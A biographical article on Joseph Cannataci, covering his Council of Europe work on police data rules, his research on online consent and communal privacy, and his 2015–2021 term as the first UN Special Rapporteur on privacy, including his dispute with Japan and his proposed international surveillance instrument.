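# Joseph Cannataci: Maltese technology law scholar and first UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy

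## Who is Joseph Cannataci, and how did he come to privacy law?

Joseph Cannataci is a Maltese professor of technology law, best known as the first United Nations Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, a post he held from 2015 to 2021. A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, appoints to report on one theme or country. When he was appointed, Cannataci had worked on privacy law for about thirty years, much of that time on what the police may do with the information they keep about people.

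### Privacy, data protection and Convention 108

The right to privacy protects people against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their private life, home and correspondence. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights sets it out in Article 12. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that have joined it, does so in Article 17. Data protection law governs how organisations may collect, use, share and keep information about identifiable people. The two overlap but don't cover all the same cases. For example, a police officer who listens at a bedroom door without taking notes invades privacy but creates no file. A shop that keeps a customer's out-of-date address may break a data protection rule even though nobody has learned anything intimate.

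Cannataci treats data protection law as a part of privacy law. The main European treaty on data protection fit that view, at least at first. It comes from the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union and also produced the European Convention on Human Rights. In 1992 the organisation's data protection experts described the treaty as the main instrument for one element of the right to privacy, in an opinion reprinted in *Recommendation No. R (87) 15* (2004), a Council of Europe compendium of papers on police data. According to a later Council of Europe paper on revising the treaty, however, the protection of personal data had acquired "an autonomous meaning" over thirty years.

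The treaty, the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing of Personal Data*, is known as Convention 108. It opened for signature on 28 January 1981 and came into force in 1985. According to the Council of Europe, every member state and nine other countries have ratified it. Each party must put the basic principles of data protection into its domestic law. A modernised version, Convention 108+, followed in 2018. An exception in Article 9 of the original shaped much of Cannataci's career. It lets states depart from the principles for certain purposes, including the suppression of crime.

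### From a Maltese doctorate to expert systems

Cannataci studied law at the universities of Malta and Oslo and received a Doctor of Laws degree from Malta in 1986, according to the CV on his University of Groningen page. His thesis became a book, *Privacy and data protection law: International Development and Maltese Perspectives* (1987). In *The catalyst* (2016), an essay for the website Privacy and Personality, he recalled dropping the topic of communal privacy, the privacy of a group against outsiders, because he had to narrow the thesis. In the same years he explored the idea of a broader right to develop one's personality freely, and he later returned to both topics.

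For the next steps his CV is the only authority. He was a project director at the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law in 1986–87, then joined the law faculty in Malta, where in 1988 he founded the Law and IT Research Unit. (The unit's name does appear on a chart that he drew up for the Council of Europe in 1994.)

One of his first subjects there was the expert system, a 1980s form of artificial intelligence. Its builders interview human specialists and write what they learn into software so that other people can use it. Leith (2010), in *The rise and fall of the legal expert system*, quotes an early enthusiast who called this "intellectual cloning". If such a program gives bad advice and somebody is hurt, liability depends largely on whether the law regards the program as goods or as a service. A maker of defective goods can often be liable without having been careless, while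 a professional who provides a service is usually liable only for falling below the standard of a competent colleague.

Cannataci (1989), in *Law, liability and expert systems*, tied the legal definition of an expert system to that distinction, and wanted the definition to cover programs for laypeople as well as professionals. He then considered whom an injured party might sue: the seller, the user, and the contributors to the system. Each could face a claim for professional malpractice or for a faulty product. He returned repeatedly to the thought that legislators might be inclined to restrict such lawsuits to avoid discouraging people from building the systems. A companion paper, *Liability for medical expert systems* (1989), made the same case to readers in medical informatics.

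### The police recommendation

Cannataci began working for the Council of Europe at about the time he finished his doctorate. According to a footnote in one of his own reports, he was in its data protection committee in 1986–87, when it was negotiating rules for police files. According to his CV, again the only source, he chaired working parties on data protection in insurance (from 1994) and in new technologies (1995–2000), and the main committee of experts on data protection (1996–98). That committee worked out how the general principles of Convention 108 applied to one sector at a time, such as medical data, direct marketing or social security.

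For the police, the result was the Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (87) 15*, which the Committee of Ministers adopted on 17 September 1987. Its central rule is that police should collect personal data only as far as they need it to prevent a real danger or suppress a specific criminal offence, and any exception requires its own national law. They should not collect data on people solely because of their race, religion, sexual behaviour or political opinions. If police have put someone on file without that person's knowledge, they should say so, where practicable, once the disclosure can no longer harm their work. They should use the data for police purposes only, keep facts apart from opinions, and delete what they no longer need. Separate conditions govern passing data to other public bodies, private parties and foreign police. An authority outside the police should supervise all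 this, and people should be able to see their files, correct them and appeal against a refusal.

The recommendation had two major weaknesses: it was not binding, and it left state security to each government's discretion. Some governments also wanted more freedom than that. Ireland reserved the right not to comply with any of it, West Germany with the limit on data collection, and the United Kingdom with the provisions on notifying people and on data about race, religion and politics. Switzerland abstained. Eight years later, a British minister told Parliament that the government had no plans to lift its reservations, according to *Police personal data* in Hansard, the official parliamentary record.

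Cannataci reviewed the recommendation three times and later reversed his verdict. The first review was prompted by the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which asked in 1992 for a binding treaty with the same principles. The ministers asked the data protection committee to find out first whether the recommendation needed revision. Experts from sixteen countries sent in reports, and Cannataci, the expert from Malta, offered to draw them together. His CV dates the review to 1993, but he presented it in March 1994.

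He sorted each request for change by whether it would clarify, strengthen, weaken or radically revise a provision. Most asked for clarification, and most came from Germany and the United Kingdom. Germany's included the largest number that would have weakened the text. Only one entry in his chart would have strengthened it. The wording was flexible enough to cover most of what governments wanted, so he saw no reason to abandon the principle of "Leave well alone". He also had a tactical reason, because he remembered how hard the 1987 negotiations had been and compared a new round to opening Pandora's box. The committee agreed with him in June 1994.

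That review relied on government experts' written accounts of their own countries. It is decent evidence that few governments wanted to change the text, but much weaker evidence that police forces were following it.

By 2007 he was gloomier. In *R (87) 15: A Slow Death?*, Cannataci, Caruana and Mifsud Bonnici (2007) recalled that security forces had opposed the recommendation from the start. An annex to the Schengen Agreement, which removed border checks between its members, had been expected to make the recommendation the working standard for European police. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, European governments agreed on measures such as data retention and biometric passports that seemed to undermine its spirit. The three writers left open whether this was the beginning of the end for the recommendation or a low point in a cycle.

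Cannataci moved to Britain in 2006 as professor of law at the University of Central Lancashire. According to his CV, he headed its law school in 2006–07 and then directed its Centre for Law, Information and Converging Technologies until 2011. His second review was *Data Protection Vision 2020* (Cannataci, 2010), a study which the Council of Europe commissioned and which confirms the professorship and the directorship. In it he wrote "It is not 'well' any more", taking back his old advice.

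He still regarded the 1987 principles as a minimum that nobody should weaken. But there was now more data, and it was easier to search. He listed twenty differences between 1987 and 2010. Phones and computers now produced records of nearly everything their owners did. Camera footage had gone digital, so software could analyse it. Police in the United States and China were already linking cameras, sensors and databases into single systems. The recommendation still had some influence, and Romania had copied almost all of it into national law in 2009. But it was optional, it was one of ten scattered texts that few legislators knew, and countries outside Europe had no stake in it. No international body could check what police forces did.

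The study offered four remedies, each more ambitious than the one before:

- turn the recommendation into a binding protocol to Convention 108, which he thought would take at least two to three years;
- do the same for all the Council of Europe's data protection recommendations, in five to six years;
- negotiate a new treaty with countries such as Brazil, China, India and the United States at the table from the beginning;
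- add to that treaty an international authority with the power to audit police forces.

He was a little unfair to his predecessors when he wrote that the reviews of 1993, 1998 and 2002 had all amounted to leaving the text alone. The Council of Europe compendium shows that the 1998 review proposed looking into a supplementary legal instrument and named gaps such as genetic data and the matching of police files with the internet.

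The third review, *Recommendation R (87) 15* (Cannataci and Caruana, 2013), added a survey of legislation in 30 of the Council of Europe's 47 member states, carried out in 2011–12. Most had adopted the recommendation in some form, but their provisions differed a good deal. Cannataci and Caruana called for a binding instrument covering both police and intelligence services, which they thought more urgent after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, exposed mass surveillance programmes in 2013. They argued that the European Union could not easily create one because its founding treaty leaves national security to its member states.

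The Union did legislate for ordinary policing, through Directive 2016/680, which sets binding rules for police data in its member states. The European Commission is now evaluating how the directive works. The *Shadow Evaluation Report* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, contributes an analysis of five countries to that evaluation.

### Consent on paper

In 2011 Cannataci became head of the University of Malta's Department of Information Policy and Governance. In the same year the University of Groningen, in the Netherlands, made him its professor of European information policy and technology law. He still holds both posts. By then he was also running large EU-funded research projects. Three of them, SMART, RESPECT and MAPPING, relate to his later work on surveillance and internet governance. CONSENT, which his CV lists among the projects he designed and led, ran from May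 2010 to April 2013 and dealt with companies.

It studied the consent users give online by ticking a box. European law lets a social network process personal data if the user agrees, so the researchers asked how meaningful that agreement was. They reviewed the practices of 107 services, ran a web questionnaire that 8,641 people in 26 countries answered, and then held more than 131 interviews. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's portal for research results, gives the main figures. Only 24% of respondents often or always read privacy policies, and 11% of those who read them claimed to understand them fully. The policies ran from 45 to 7,500 words, and some small services had none. Ireland and the United Kingdom, where people were very familiar with the internet, had the largest shares of people who didn't read the policies.

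These habits are self-reported, and people probably overstate how often they read the small print, so they may well read it even less than they say. CONSENT's *Consumer Sentiment Regarding Privacy on User-Generated Content Services in the Digital Economy* (2013), the project's policy brief, concluded that informed consent is an unreasonable safeguard when one side writes all the terms. Its proposals included short standard warnings modelled on medicine labels. The researchers also wanted services to offer a reasonably priced version to users who refuse profiling.

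### Privacy where there is no word for it

Communal privacy, a topic Cannataci had cut from his thesis, became a long-running side project. He credits the first chapter of Barrington Moore's book *Privacy* (1984) with the idea of looking at how indigenous communities behave. He says he has since done fieldwork with herding and hunter-gatherer peoples in Kenya, Brazil, Borneo and peninsular Malaysia. His CV lists the Ogiek, Samburu and Turkana in Kenya.

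Some of these cultures have no word for privacy, which makes it hard to ask about. Cannataci worked with cognitive psychologists and anthropologists on an interview guide that could be used anywhere, from Borneo to Sicilian villages. The interviewers first identified behaviour and values connected with privacy, then asked why it mattered. Privacy and Personality reports his preliminary findings. People without the word still had rules about information and private spaces, and many communities protected the group from outsiders at least as carefully as the individual.

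If that is right, it counts against the view that Africans largely felt no need for privacy, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Looking Back to Forge Ahead* attributes to scholars who start from a European or American concept of it. Cannataci's evidence is hard to judge because in 2016 he still hoped to publish the results as a book, *The right that never [quite] was*, and it is not among the recent titles on his 2024 CV.

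The interviews also took him back to the other idea from his doctoral years. After asking people why privacy mattered, he came to see it mainly as a means of giving a person room to develop a personality without interference. He still insists that privacy is a universal right, enforceable on its own. He says the argument was well received in many countries, especially by parents, but this is his impression from conversations, and he gives no figures.

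### Later posts and honours

The University of Malta lists him as head of department there and part-time co-director of a research group on security, technology and privacy at Groningen. His *Curriculum Vitae* on the website of Romania's national intelligence academy (ANIMV) also lists him as deputy dean of his Maltese faculty. In 2022–23 he led expert work for the Council of Europe on interpreting Convention 108+.

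His profiles also list a Brandeis privacy prize from the United States in 2016 and the French rank of officer in the Ordre des Palmes académiques. The year of the French honour is uncertain. Most of the profiles give 2002, but the University of Groningen page gives both 2002 and 2005, with a link to a *Times of Malta* item from May 2005 for the later date. All of these pages seem to draw on his own CV.

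In March 2024 he received Ghent University's Amnesty International Chair, which the university has awarded since 2007 for lasting contributions to human rights, according to *Amnesty International Leerstoel 2026* (2026) by the Ghent arts centre VIERNULVIER. The centre's announcement of his lecture, *Amnesty International Leerstoel* (2024), attributes the choice to his pioneering work on privacy as a personality right, alongside freedom of expression and access to information.

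## How did he become the first UN privacy rapporteur, and what could he do in the post?

The post grew out of Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Germany and Brazil took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which expressed concern in resolution 68/167 about the effect of surveillance on human rights. In December 2014, according to Seidler's *Privacy in the Digital Age* (2016), the Assembly asked the Human Rights Council to consider appointing an expert on privacy. Ninety-two NGOs supported the idea in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2015), arguing that the UN needed somebody to monitor privacy continuously and give authoritative guidance on what the right covers. The Council unanimously created the post in resolution 28/16 on 26 March 2015, a decision Human Rights Watch credited to sustained efforts by Germany and Brazil.

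### What a rapporteur can and can't do

The privacy rapporteur serves for three years, can serve a second term, and reports every year to both the Council and the General Assembly. The rapporteur can also take up complaints, write to governments, visit countries that agree to it, and speak to the press. Cannataci described how he handled complaints in his first report, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy* (2016). He would write to both the complainant and the government, try to establish the facts and, if necessary, recommend a remedy. If the case was urgent and letters weren't working, he might voice his concern publicly.

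He had no power to force anyone to answer him. The Council called on states to reply promptly to the rapporteur's letters, "consider favourably" requests for visits, and "consider implementing" recommendations, according to a press release quoted by the American Society of International Law. A state that did none of this faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

Rapporteurs work for neither a government nor the UN, which is supposed to keep them independent. The International Commission of Jurists (2015), an organisation of judges and lawyers, warned prospective candidates that they would receive only travel expenses. In practice a rapporteur needs another job, and Cannataci kept his professorships in Malta and Groningen.

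### The second choice

Applications closed on 30 April 2015. A consultative group of ambassadors then assessed the candidates on behalf of the Council's president, who made the appointment. Privacy International's *Human rights organisations outline qualifications wanted for Special Rapporteur* had described this procedure. Thirty people applied, including Jacob Kohnstamm, the Dutch data protection regulator; Peter Schaar, a former German data protection regulator; and Marc Rotenberg, the president of EPIC, an American privacy group. The list comes from Carson's *UN To Announce Rapporteur for Privacy Tomorrow, and It's A Surprise Twist*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

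The five ambassadors came from Saudi Arabia, which chaired the group, and from Algeria, Chile, Greece and Poland. They ranked Katrin Nyman-Metcalf first. She was a professor of law and technology in Tallinn and head of research at the Estonian e-Governance Academy. Cannataci came second, and José Luis Piñar, a former head of the Spanish data protection agency, came third.

The Council's president, Joachim Rücker of Germany, then passed over Nyman-Metcalf and proposed Cannataci. Reuters reported that activist groups had said she would not be a strong enough critic of American surveillance. Rücker was less specific, saying that people had raised concerns about whether she was the best qualified candidate "for this specific position". Of the six posts he was filling at that session, this was the only one for which he didn't take the group's first choice.

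Nyman-Metcalf told the IAPP that the opposition had come from some states as well as some campaigners. She attributed it mainly to "UN politics" and said that certain states would have preferred someone with a different background or nationality. Her account is compatible with Reuters's. Rücker said only that he had considered the views of "group representatives and states", so it is hard to tell whose objections counted most.

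In his application, Cannataci wrote that he had spent thirty years almost exclusively on privacy and human rights, on several continents and among indigenous societies. He called himself "a veteran of inter-governmental bodies" who could get agreement on a legal text without giving up its principles, which was a fair description of his years at the Council of Europe. He had not sought the backing of any government or NGO, because he wanted to be "everybody's special rapporteur".

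Sources differ on the date of his appointment. Cannataci and the University of Groningen's *Prof. Joseph Cannataci appointed United Nations special rapporteur* (2015) give 3 July 2015. His first UN report gives 1 August, the day his term began.

Campaigners welcomed the appointment. Rotenberg, one of the losing candidates, said that the Council had "made a good decision", according to EPIC's *UN Appoints Special Rapporteur on Right to Privacy*. Privacy International's *Non-governmental organisations welcome the appointment of the UN Special Rapporteur* came with a letter from 23 groups, most of them working in the Global South. The groups told him about state surveillance, the growing industry that sold tools for it, and governments that treated privacy as an obstacle to security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, expected him to develop "a common substantive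 interpretation" of the right and to guide both states and companies.

### "A rather bad joke"

Less than a month after taking office, he gave the *Guardian* an interview in which he mainly criticised Britain, whose signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had featured heavily in Snowden's documents. He called British oversight of surveillance "a rather bad joke at its citizens' expense" and asked how long people could go on laughing it off. Silicon Republic's *UK surveillance ‘worse than Orwell’ claims UN privacy chief* (2015) quotes the remark and reports that he thought the situation was worse than anything in George Orwell's *1984*. According to KitGuru's *UN privacy chief wants internet Geneva convention*, he also wanted a new international law to protect people online, modelled on the Geneva conventions, which protect people in wartime.

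He gave the broadcaster RT a more specific version of the criticism, which the IAPP summarised. It is easier to test than the comparison with Orwell, and more useful. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal all had oversight powers. He said none of them had the resources to check one of the largest intelligence establishments in the Western world.

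### The ten-point plan

His first report came out in March 2016. He called it modest and preliminary, since he had been in the job for about six months, and he set no order of priority. Its centrepiece was a plan with ten points:

1. Work out what "the right to privacy" means, and should mean, in the twenty-first century.
2. Teach people what their rights are and how companies make money from their data.
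3. Set up a permanent dialogue that brings NGOs and privacy regulators together with police and intelligence services.
4. Look for legal and practical safeguards, and for real remedies when somebody's privacy has suffered.
5. Promote technical safeguards such as encryption.
6. Talk to companies about business models that depend on personal data.
7. Encourage national and regional systems of protection, together with data protection commissioners.
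8. Work with campaign groups, of which he had already met 40.
9. Get states to be open about cyberwar, espionage and mass surveillance, and move them towards "cyberpeace".
10. Develop international law.

The last point depended on the first, because Cannataci argued that privacy had no binding and universally accepted definition, so a promise to protect it would mean little even if 193 countries made it. He proposed to start by asking why people need privacy. His answer was still that it serves the free development of personality, and he now added that freedom of expression and access to information do too.

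The world's data protection commissioners had urged Cannataci to start negotiations, within his first term, on a protocol that would add to Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He replied that the timing should probably depend on the discussion about what privacy means. He also ruled out a single global convention covering all privacy or internet issues, and expected international law to develop in small steps. This position was much more cautious than the Geneva convention he had discussed in the August interview, although he still thought some topics, such as which country's law applies online, would need a treaty.

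Journalists were more interested in the report's comments on Britain. The Investigatory Powers Bill, then before Parliament, would let the authorities intercept communications and hack devices in bulk. *U.K. Snooper’s Charter Appears To Break European Privacy Law, Says U.N. Expert* (Meyer, 2016) led with Cannataci's view that the bill failed the standards of two recent judgments. In *Schrems*, the European Union's highest court held that laws giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromise the essence of the right to private life. In *Zakharov*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia's system of secret telephone interception.

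Cannataci read *Zakharov* as outlawing mass surveillance systems, but the passage he quoted is narrower. It describes a system in which the secret services can tap anyone directly, without showing a warrant, as "particularly prone to abuse" and therefore in great need of safeguards. It does not settle whether bulk interception with strong safeguards would be lawful. He was also fairer to Britain than the headlines suggested, praising three parliamentary committees for criticising the bill and the government for using it to strengthen oversight.

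Elsewhere in the report he praised the Netherlands and the United States for declining to require back doors in encryption. He called other governments' attempts to hold on to intrusive powers "ill-conceived, ill-advised, ill-judged, ill-timed and occasionally ill-mannered".

The report had a mixed reception. Seidler, who worked for the Internet Society, an organisation that promotes an open internet, found it worth exploring and singled out the point on technical safeguards. A commentator on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, welcomed the talk of cyberpeace and remedies for victims, but complained that the ten points were virtually the same as the ones Cannataci had outlined in August and was troubled that he still hadn't chosen his priorities. The commentator also feared that Cannataci's interest in cultural differences could give governments an excuse for restrictions in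 the name of morals or public wellbeing, weakening protections that human rights law already guaranteed.

The complaint about slow progress seems right. The one about culture is more doubtful, because Cannataci was looking for core values that every culture shares, and said he wanted to keep differences at the fringes from sidetracking the debate. A government could still use the statement that nobody has agreed on what privacy is as an excuse. The commentary's claim that the report did not cover encryption is wrong.

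### A critical friend without much of a budget

Cannataci's chapter "Games people play", in Vermeulen and Lievens's *Data Protection and Privacy under Pressure* (2017), describes how he saw the job. It draws on his experience and personal archives and leaves most of the countries and officials unnamed, so outsiders can't check much of it.

He saw his role as being a "critical friend" to governments. The idea came from a 2006 speech by Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, who said that even democratically elected governments can't be left to police themselves. Cannataci also liked the Electronic Frontier Foundation's description of his task, because it matched what he thought an unpaid volunteer could reasonably achieve.

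Governments often did not return his friendship. He wrote that embassy staff of one country had threatened him with serious consequences, and that another country, which presented itself as a champion of human rights, questioned whether he could consider individual complaints. He wondered whether one telephone call had been a death threat or whether the job was making him paranoid. He also accused some international NGOs of going along with the prevailing diplomatic mood when they should have resisted it.

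His main complaint was about money. He suggested that when a project gets too few resources to meet its aims, it is reasonable to ask whether somebody set it up to fail. By his account, a rapporteur could expect roughly one staff member in Geneva, who was not a specialist in the subject, and a very small travel budget. He said that when he complained, a senior UN official, whom he did not name, told him the organisation treated rapporteurs badly because ten or twenty people would rush to replace anyone who resigned.

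In his first report he called the UN's support "woefully inadequate", but he also thanked the Council for giving him more support than any previous rapporteur had received. The UN had lent him one full-time human rights officer on a temporary contract and was about to recruit two part-time staff and a part-time consultant. He raised outside money for a postdoctoral researcher, and colleagues at his two universities helped without pay. He planned to raise more money, and told anyone who found the ten-point plan overambitious to contribute to it. In the 2017 chapter he quoted a warning that such outside support might raise questions about a rapporteur's independence.

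### 101 letters

A communication is a formal letter from a rapporteur to a government about an alleged violation, a law or a bill. An urgent appeal concerns something that is happening or about to happen, and an allegation letter usually concerns something that has already happened. Letters about laws, bills and policies fall under "other". Rapporteurs often sign together when a case touches several rights. In an annex to his final report, Cannataci (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and privacy, and children’s privacy*, gave the figures from June 2015 to the end of 2020:

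| Type of letter | Sent jointly | Sent by Cannataci alone | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent appeals | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Allegation letters | 60 | 5 | 58 |
| Other letters | 19 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 16 | 77 |

Governments may have answered fewer than three in four letters, because some letters received two or three replies. For example, the five allegation letters that he sent alone received seven replies. The table also counts every reply equally, whether the government conceded a point or rejected the whole letter.

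The figures also don't show how much of this he initiated, since he sometimes started a joint letter and often joined one at another rapporteur's request. He had taken part in only two joint actions by March 2016, but 30 of the 101 letters date from 2020, when the pandemic ruled out official country visits.

### The letter to Japan

One of his letters caused a public row with the Japanese government. In March 2017 Shinzo Abe's cabinet proposed a bill to criminalise planning certain offences. The bill covered 277 types of crime, from arson to breach of copyright, according to the CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms. The government said it needed the law to join a UN treaty against organised crime and to protect the 2020 Tokyo Olympics from terrorism.

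Cannataci wrote to Abe on 18 May. He objected that the bill defined "planning" and "preparatory actions" too vaguely, and that many of the offences had no apparent connection with terrorism or organised crime. One was the theft of forest products from reserved forests. (One defence of including it was that timber thieves might be funding terrorists.) The bill also didn't make clear what counted as an organised group, so the authorities might use it against legitimate NGOs.

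The bill concerned privacy because, to prove that people are planning a crime, police need to know what they are saying to one another. It therefore encouraged surveillance, and Cannataci found no new safeguards in it.

The Japanese government protested the next day through the office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. According to Cannataci's account, published in Privacy and Personality, the government repeated that Japan needed the law to join the treaty and did not mention his points about privacy. On 22 May Yoshihide Suga, the chief cabinet secretary, called the letter "clearly inappropriate". Suga denied that the law would restrict privacy arbitrarily, and complained that Cannataci had published his concerns before the government could explain the bill to him. In an email to Reuters, reported by NDTV, Cannataci replied that these were "angry words" with "no substance". He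 stood by "every single word, fullstop and comma" of his letter.

The lower house passed the bill on 23 May, the day after Suga's attack, according to a press report on Privacy and Personality. Abe then called Cannataci's assessment "extremely unbalanced" and hardly that of an objective expert.

The two sides even disagreed about whom he spoke for. After Abe met the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, at a summit in Italy, Japan's foreign ministry reported that Guterres had said rapporteurs act as individuals and their views don't necessarily reflect those of the UN. Guterres's spokesperson said only that they are independent experts who report directly to the Human Rights Council. Human Rights Now's *Japan* (2017), by a Tokyo group that opposed the bill, called the Japanese version misleading, but the two versions are closer than that suggests. Because a rapporteur does not speak for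 the UN, he is free to write such a letter, and a government can dismiss it as one professor's opinion.

The bill became law on 15 June, four weeks after the letter. Japan sent a full answer in August. *Japan's response to the letter issued by Prof. Joseph Cannataci* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2017) begins by describing the country's record of constructive dialogue with rapporteurs. It rejected all his concerns, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Japanese gov't in response to UN expert rejects all concerns over privacy* (2017), which drew on the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. In October, Cannataci told the Kyodo news agency that the shortcomings of the government's arguments "would presumably be obvious to the most casual of observers" (The Japan Times, 2017).

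The letter got a detailed reply, but only after the vote. The letter gave the bill's opponents in Japan an outside authority to cite, and lawyers campaigning against the bill displayed Cannataci's picture at a press conference on the day the lower house voted. His later remarks don't seem much like those of a critical friend, though, and their tone probably made it easier for ministers to argue about his manners than about the definition of "planning".

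### Assange, Moreno and the end of his term

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, and President Lenín Moreno of Ecuador both complained to Cannataci, alleging that their privacy had been infringed. Assange had lived for years in Ecuador's embassy in London, until Moreno withdrew his asylum in 2019. The list of activities in Cannataci's final report includes "intensive work" on the two complaints and the preparation of interim reports, but no findings.

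His second term ended in 2021. He wrote that his final report completed the workplan he had presented in 2016. That is true of most of the thematic studies, but he acknowledged that his draft treaty text on surveillance, which fell under the plan's tenth point, international law, had not progressed.

Ana Brian Nougrères, a lawyer from Uruguay, succeeded him. *Mandate of Special Rapporteur on the Right to Privacy* (UN Human Rights Council, 2024) records that the Council renewed the post without a vote in April 2024. *HRC 61* (MacPhail, 2026) describes a gap in the law that she brought to the Council's attention in March 2026. International rules cover the transfer of personal data from one state to another, but not its direct collection from abroad, and people whose data is taken that way may have no effective remedy. Cannataci had called for "remedies across borders" in his first report,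 ten years earlier.

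## What did he try to change about government surveillance?

Cannataci mainly wanted a detailed international agreement on government-led surveillance, meaning monitoring by or for police and intelligence services. He argued for it in his 2017 report to the UN Human Rights Council and, more bluntly, in "Games people play", his chapter in Vermeulen and Lievens's book.

### Why he thought existing law was not enough

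His argument starts from the fact that people have little legal protection against surveillance from other countries. In an annex to his 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he used the email provider Yahoo as an example. Hackers broke into 500 million Yahoo accounts in 2014, and American prosecutors later charged two Russian intelligence officers over the breach. According to press reports, Yahoo also scanned its users' incoming mail for an American agency. Cannataci took no position on whether the allegations were true, but he found no good recourse for a Yahoo user in France in either case.

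Most states also protect foreigners less from surveillance than their own citizens. Cannataci considered this discriminatory and illogical, since EU citizens had carried out most of the recent terrorist attacks in Europe. He wanted surveillance to depend on reasonable suspicion, regardless of "the passport in your pocket".

The second premise is that the human rights treaties are too general to help. They establish a right to privacy but don't specify who must approve a wiretap, how long an agency may keep the recording, or where a foreigner can complain. European states had spent forty years adding those details through Convention 108, recommendations for particular sectors and EU legislation, while the UN had added almost nothing. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention covers electronic evidence only for criminal justice, so most of what Edward Snowden exposed falls outside it.

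Cannataci said that more than 80% of UN members had no law that adequately regulated even domestic surveillance, and that three-quarters had no detailed remedies for people under surveillance by another state. He didn't explain how he had counted, and "adequately" is his own judgement, so these figures are best read as an expert's estimate.

The United States disagreed that a new instrument was needed. In October 2017 its delegation told a committee of the UN General Assembly that existing instruments provided "a sufficient and appropriate framework". Cannataci called this "utter baloney" in the chapter. He pointed to a UN group of government experts on information security, which had agreed in 2013 and 2015 that international law applies online but broke up in June 2017 without agreeing on how it applies.

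He also tried to explain why so few governments wanted to discuss the subject. He wrote that well over a hundred states appeared to exchange intelligence with at least one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, that some also received surveillance equipment from them, and that none wanted to upset its supplier. This is plausible, but he named no countries and relied heavily on what diplomats had told him in private.

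He concluded that only a multilateral agreement could supply the missing rules and remedies. This is the weakest step in the argument. If governments avoid the subject because they depend on a powerful ally, the same dependence will stop them from signing a treaty the ally dislikes. He answered that a treaty can start with a few willing states and gain members gradually, as other treaties have. He didn't expect a treaty during his term.

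### What he wanted the law to restrict

Cannataci was especially critical of bulk surveillance, the collection of data about many people, most of whom are not suspected of anything. In 2017 he wrote that he had seen little or no evidence that some of the most intrusive new powers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States were effective or proportionate. Because most terrorist attackers had already been known to the authorities, he suspected that spending money on following suspects and infiltrating their groups would achieve more than spending it on electronic collection.

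He also objected that criminals or hostile governments can steal a large store of personal data, and that a future government can abuse it. These dangers would remain even if bulk surveillance did catch terrorists. He thought the risk of abuse by a future government was serious enough to rule out collecting the data.

For targeted surveillance, he proposed an international data access warrant. States that joined the scheme would each contribute independent judges to a pool. A Belgian investigator who wanted data from a company abroad, for example, would apply to a panel of these judges and show reasonable suspicion. If the panel agreed, its warrant would be valid in every participating country.

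An international warrant would have helped companies as well as investigators, because a company would no longer have had to choose between one country's order and another country's law. Microsoft, for example, was fighting an American warrant for data it held outside the United States, and Cannataci filed a brief in the case at the US Supreme Court in December 2017. But states that would not even discuss their surveillance would have had to let a panel of mostly foreign judges decide on access to data in their territory.

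### How the draft came about

The draft legal instrument grew out of EU-funded research that Cannataci had led before his UN appointment. The SMART and RESPECT projects came first, followed by MAPPING, which produced the draft. MAPPING started in March 2014 and brought together academics, officials, internet companies and campaign groups to discuss internet governance, privacy and intellectual property, according to CORDIS.

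His 2017 report described MAPPING as a "pre-existing initiative" whose results he intended to monitor, and said it would be premature for him to take a position on its text. It did not mention that he ran the project. A joint notice from his UN office and MAPPING said so later that year, and so did a footnote in his 2018 report. Using research money for work that the UN would not fund was not improper, but governments reading the 2017 report could easily have thought the idea had independent support.

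The consultations began in Washington in 2015 and continued in Malta, New York, Miami and Paris, where about 50 experts worked on the text in September 2017. Police officers discussed it at Interpol's headquarters in Lyon, and intelligence overseers saw it in Brussels. Cannataci put it online in January 2018. It had 17 articles and ran to 37 pages with the commentary (Talmon, 2018, *No need for legal instrument on electronic surveillance and privacy*). One provision would have stopped governments from deploying any new surveillance system until an independent outside body had assessed its effect on human rights.

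He offered it as a basis for a treaty, a non-binding recommendation or a model for national laws. Governments regularly asked him for a model law, and he knew of no country whose legislation he could recommend without reservations.

By his account, reactions were encouraging but far from unanimous. Lawyers' associations strongly supported the draft, including the international warrant. Police organisations were interested but wanted two or three more years to consult their members. Intelligence officials said some countries already complied with 90% of it, but the rules on targeted and bulk surveillance needed to be more practical. Campaign groups worried about the timing, the wording and the risk that some states would use negotiations to weaken existing protections.

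In 2018 he therefore asked the Human Rights Council to consider the draft rather than adopt it, and invited interested states to contact him. He thought a text might be ready for the Council by 2021.

### "Thirty-seven words"

The governments that spoke in the Council on 6 March 2018 objected even to this. Ermert (2018), in *UN Rapporteur For Privacy Rebuffed On Surveillance Oversight Negotiations*, reports that the United States considered national surveillance systems too complex and too different for a common instrument, and thought one might have unforeseen consequences for public safety and privacy. The United States and China agreed that a treaty process went beyond Cannataci's mandate. Brazil, speaking for the countries that had sponsored his post, including Germany, said that a binding instrument "seems unnecessary" because international law already protected privacy. The European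 Union took a similar view.

The objection about his mandate is weak, because the Human Rights Council had told him to identify obstacles to privacy and propose ways to deal with them. That allowed him to suggest a treaty, though not to negotiate one.

Cannataci replied that the right to privacy consisted of thirty-seven words, repeated in the Universal Declaration and the Covenant, and that this was "a statement of a right", not a legal framework. (In English the two articles have 38 and 41 words.) He contrasted them with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has about 55,000 words and doesn't even cover national security. Ermert gives the regulation's length as 540,866 words, which is roughly ten times too high.

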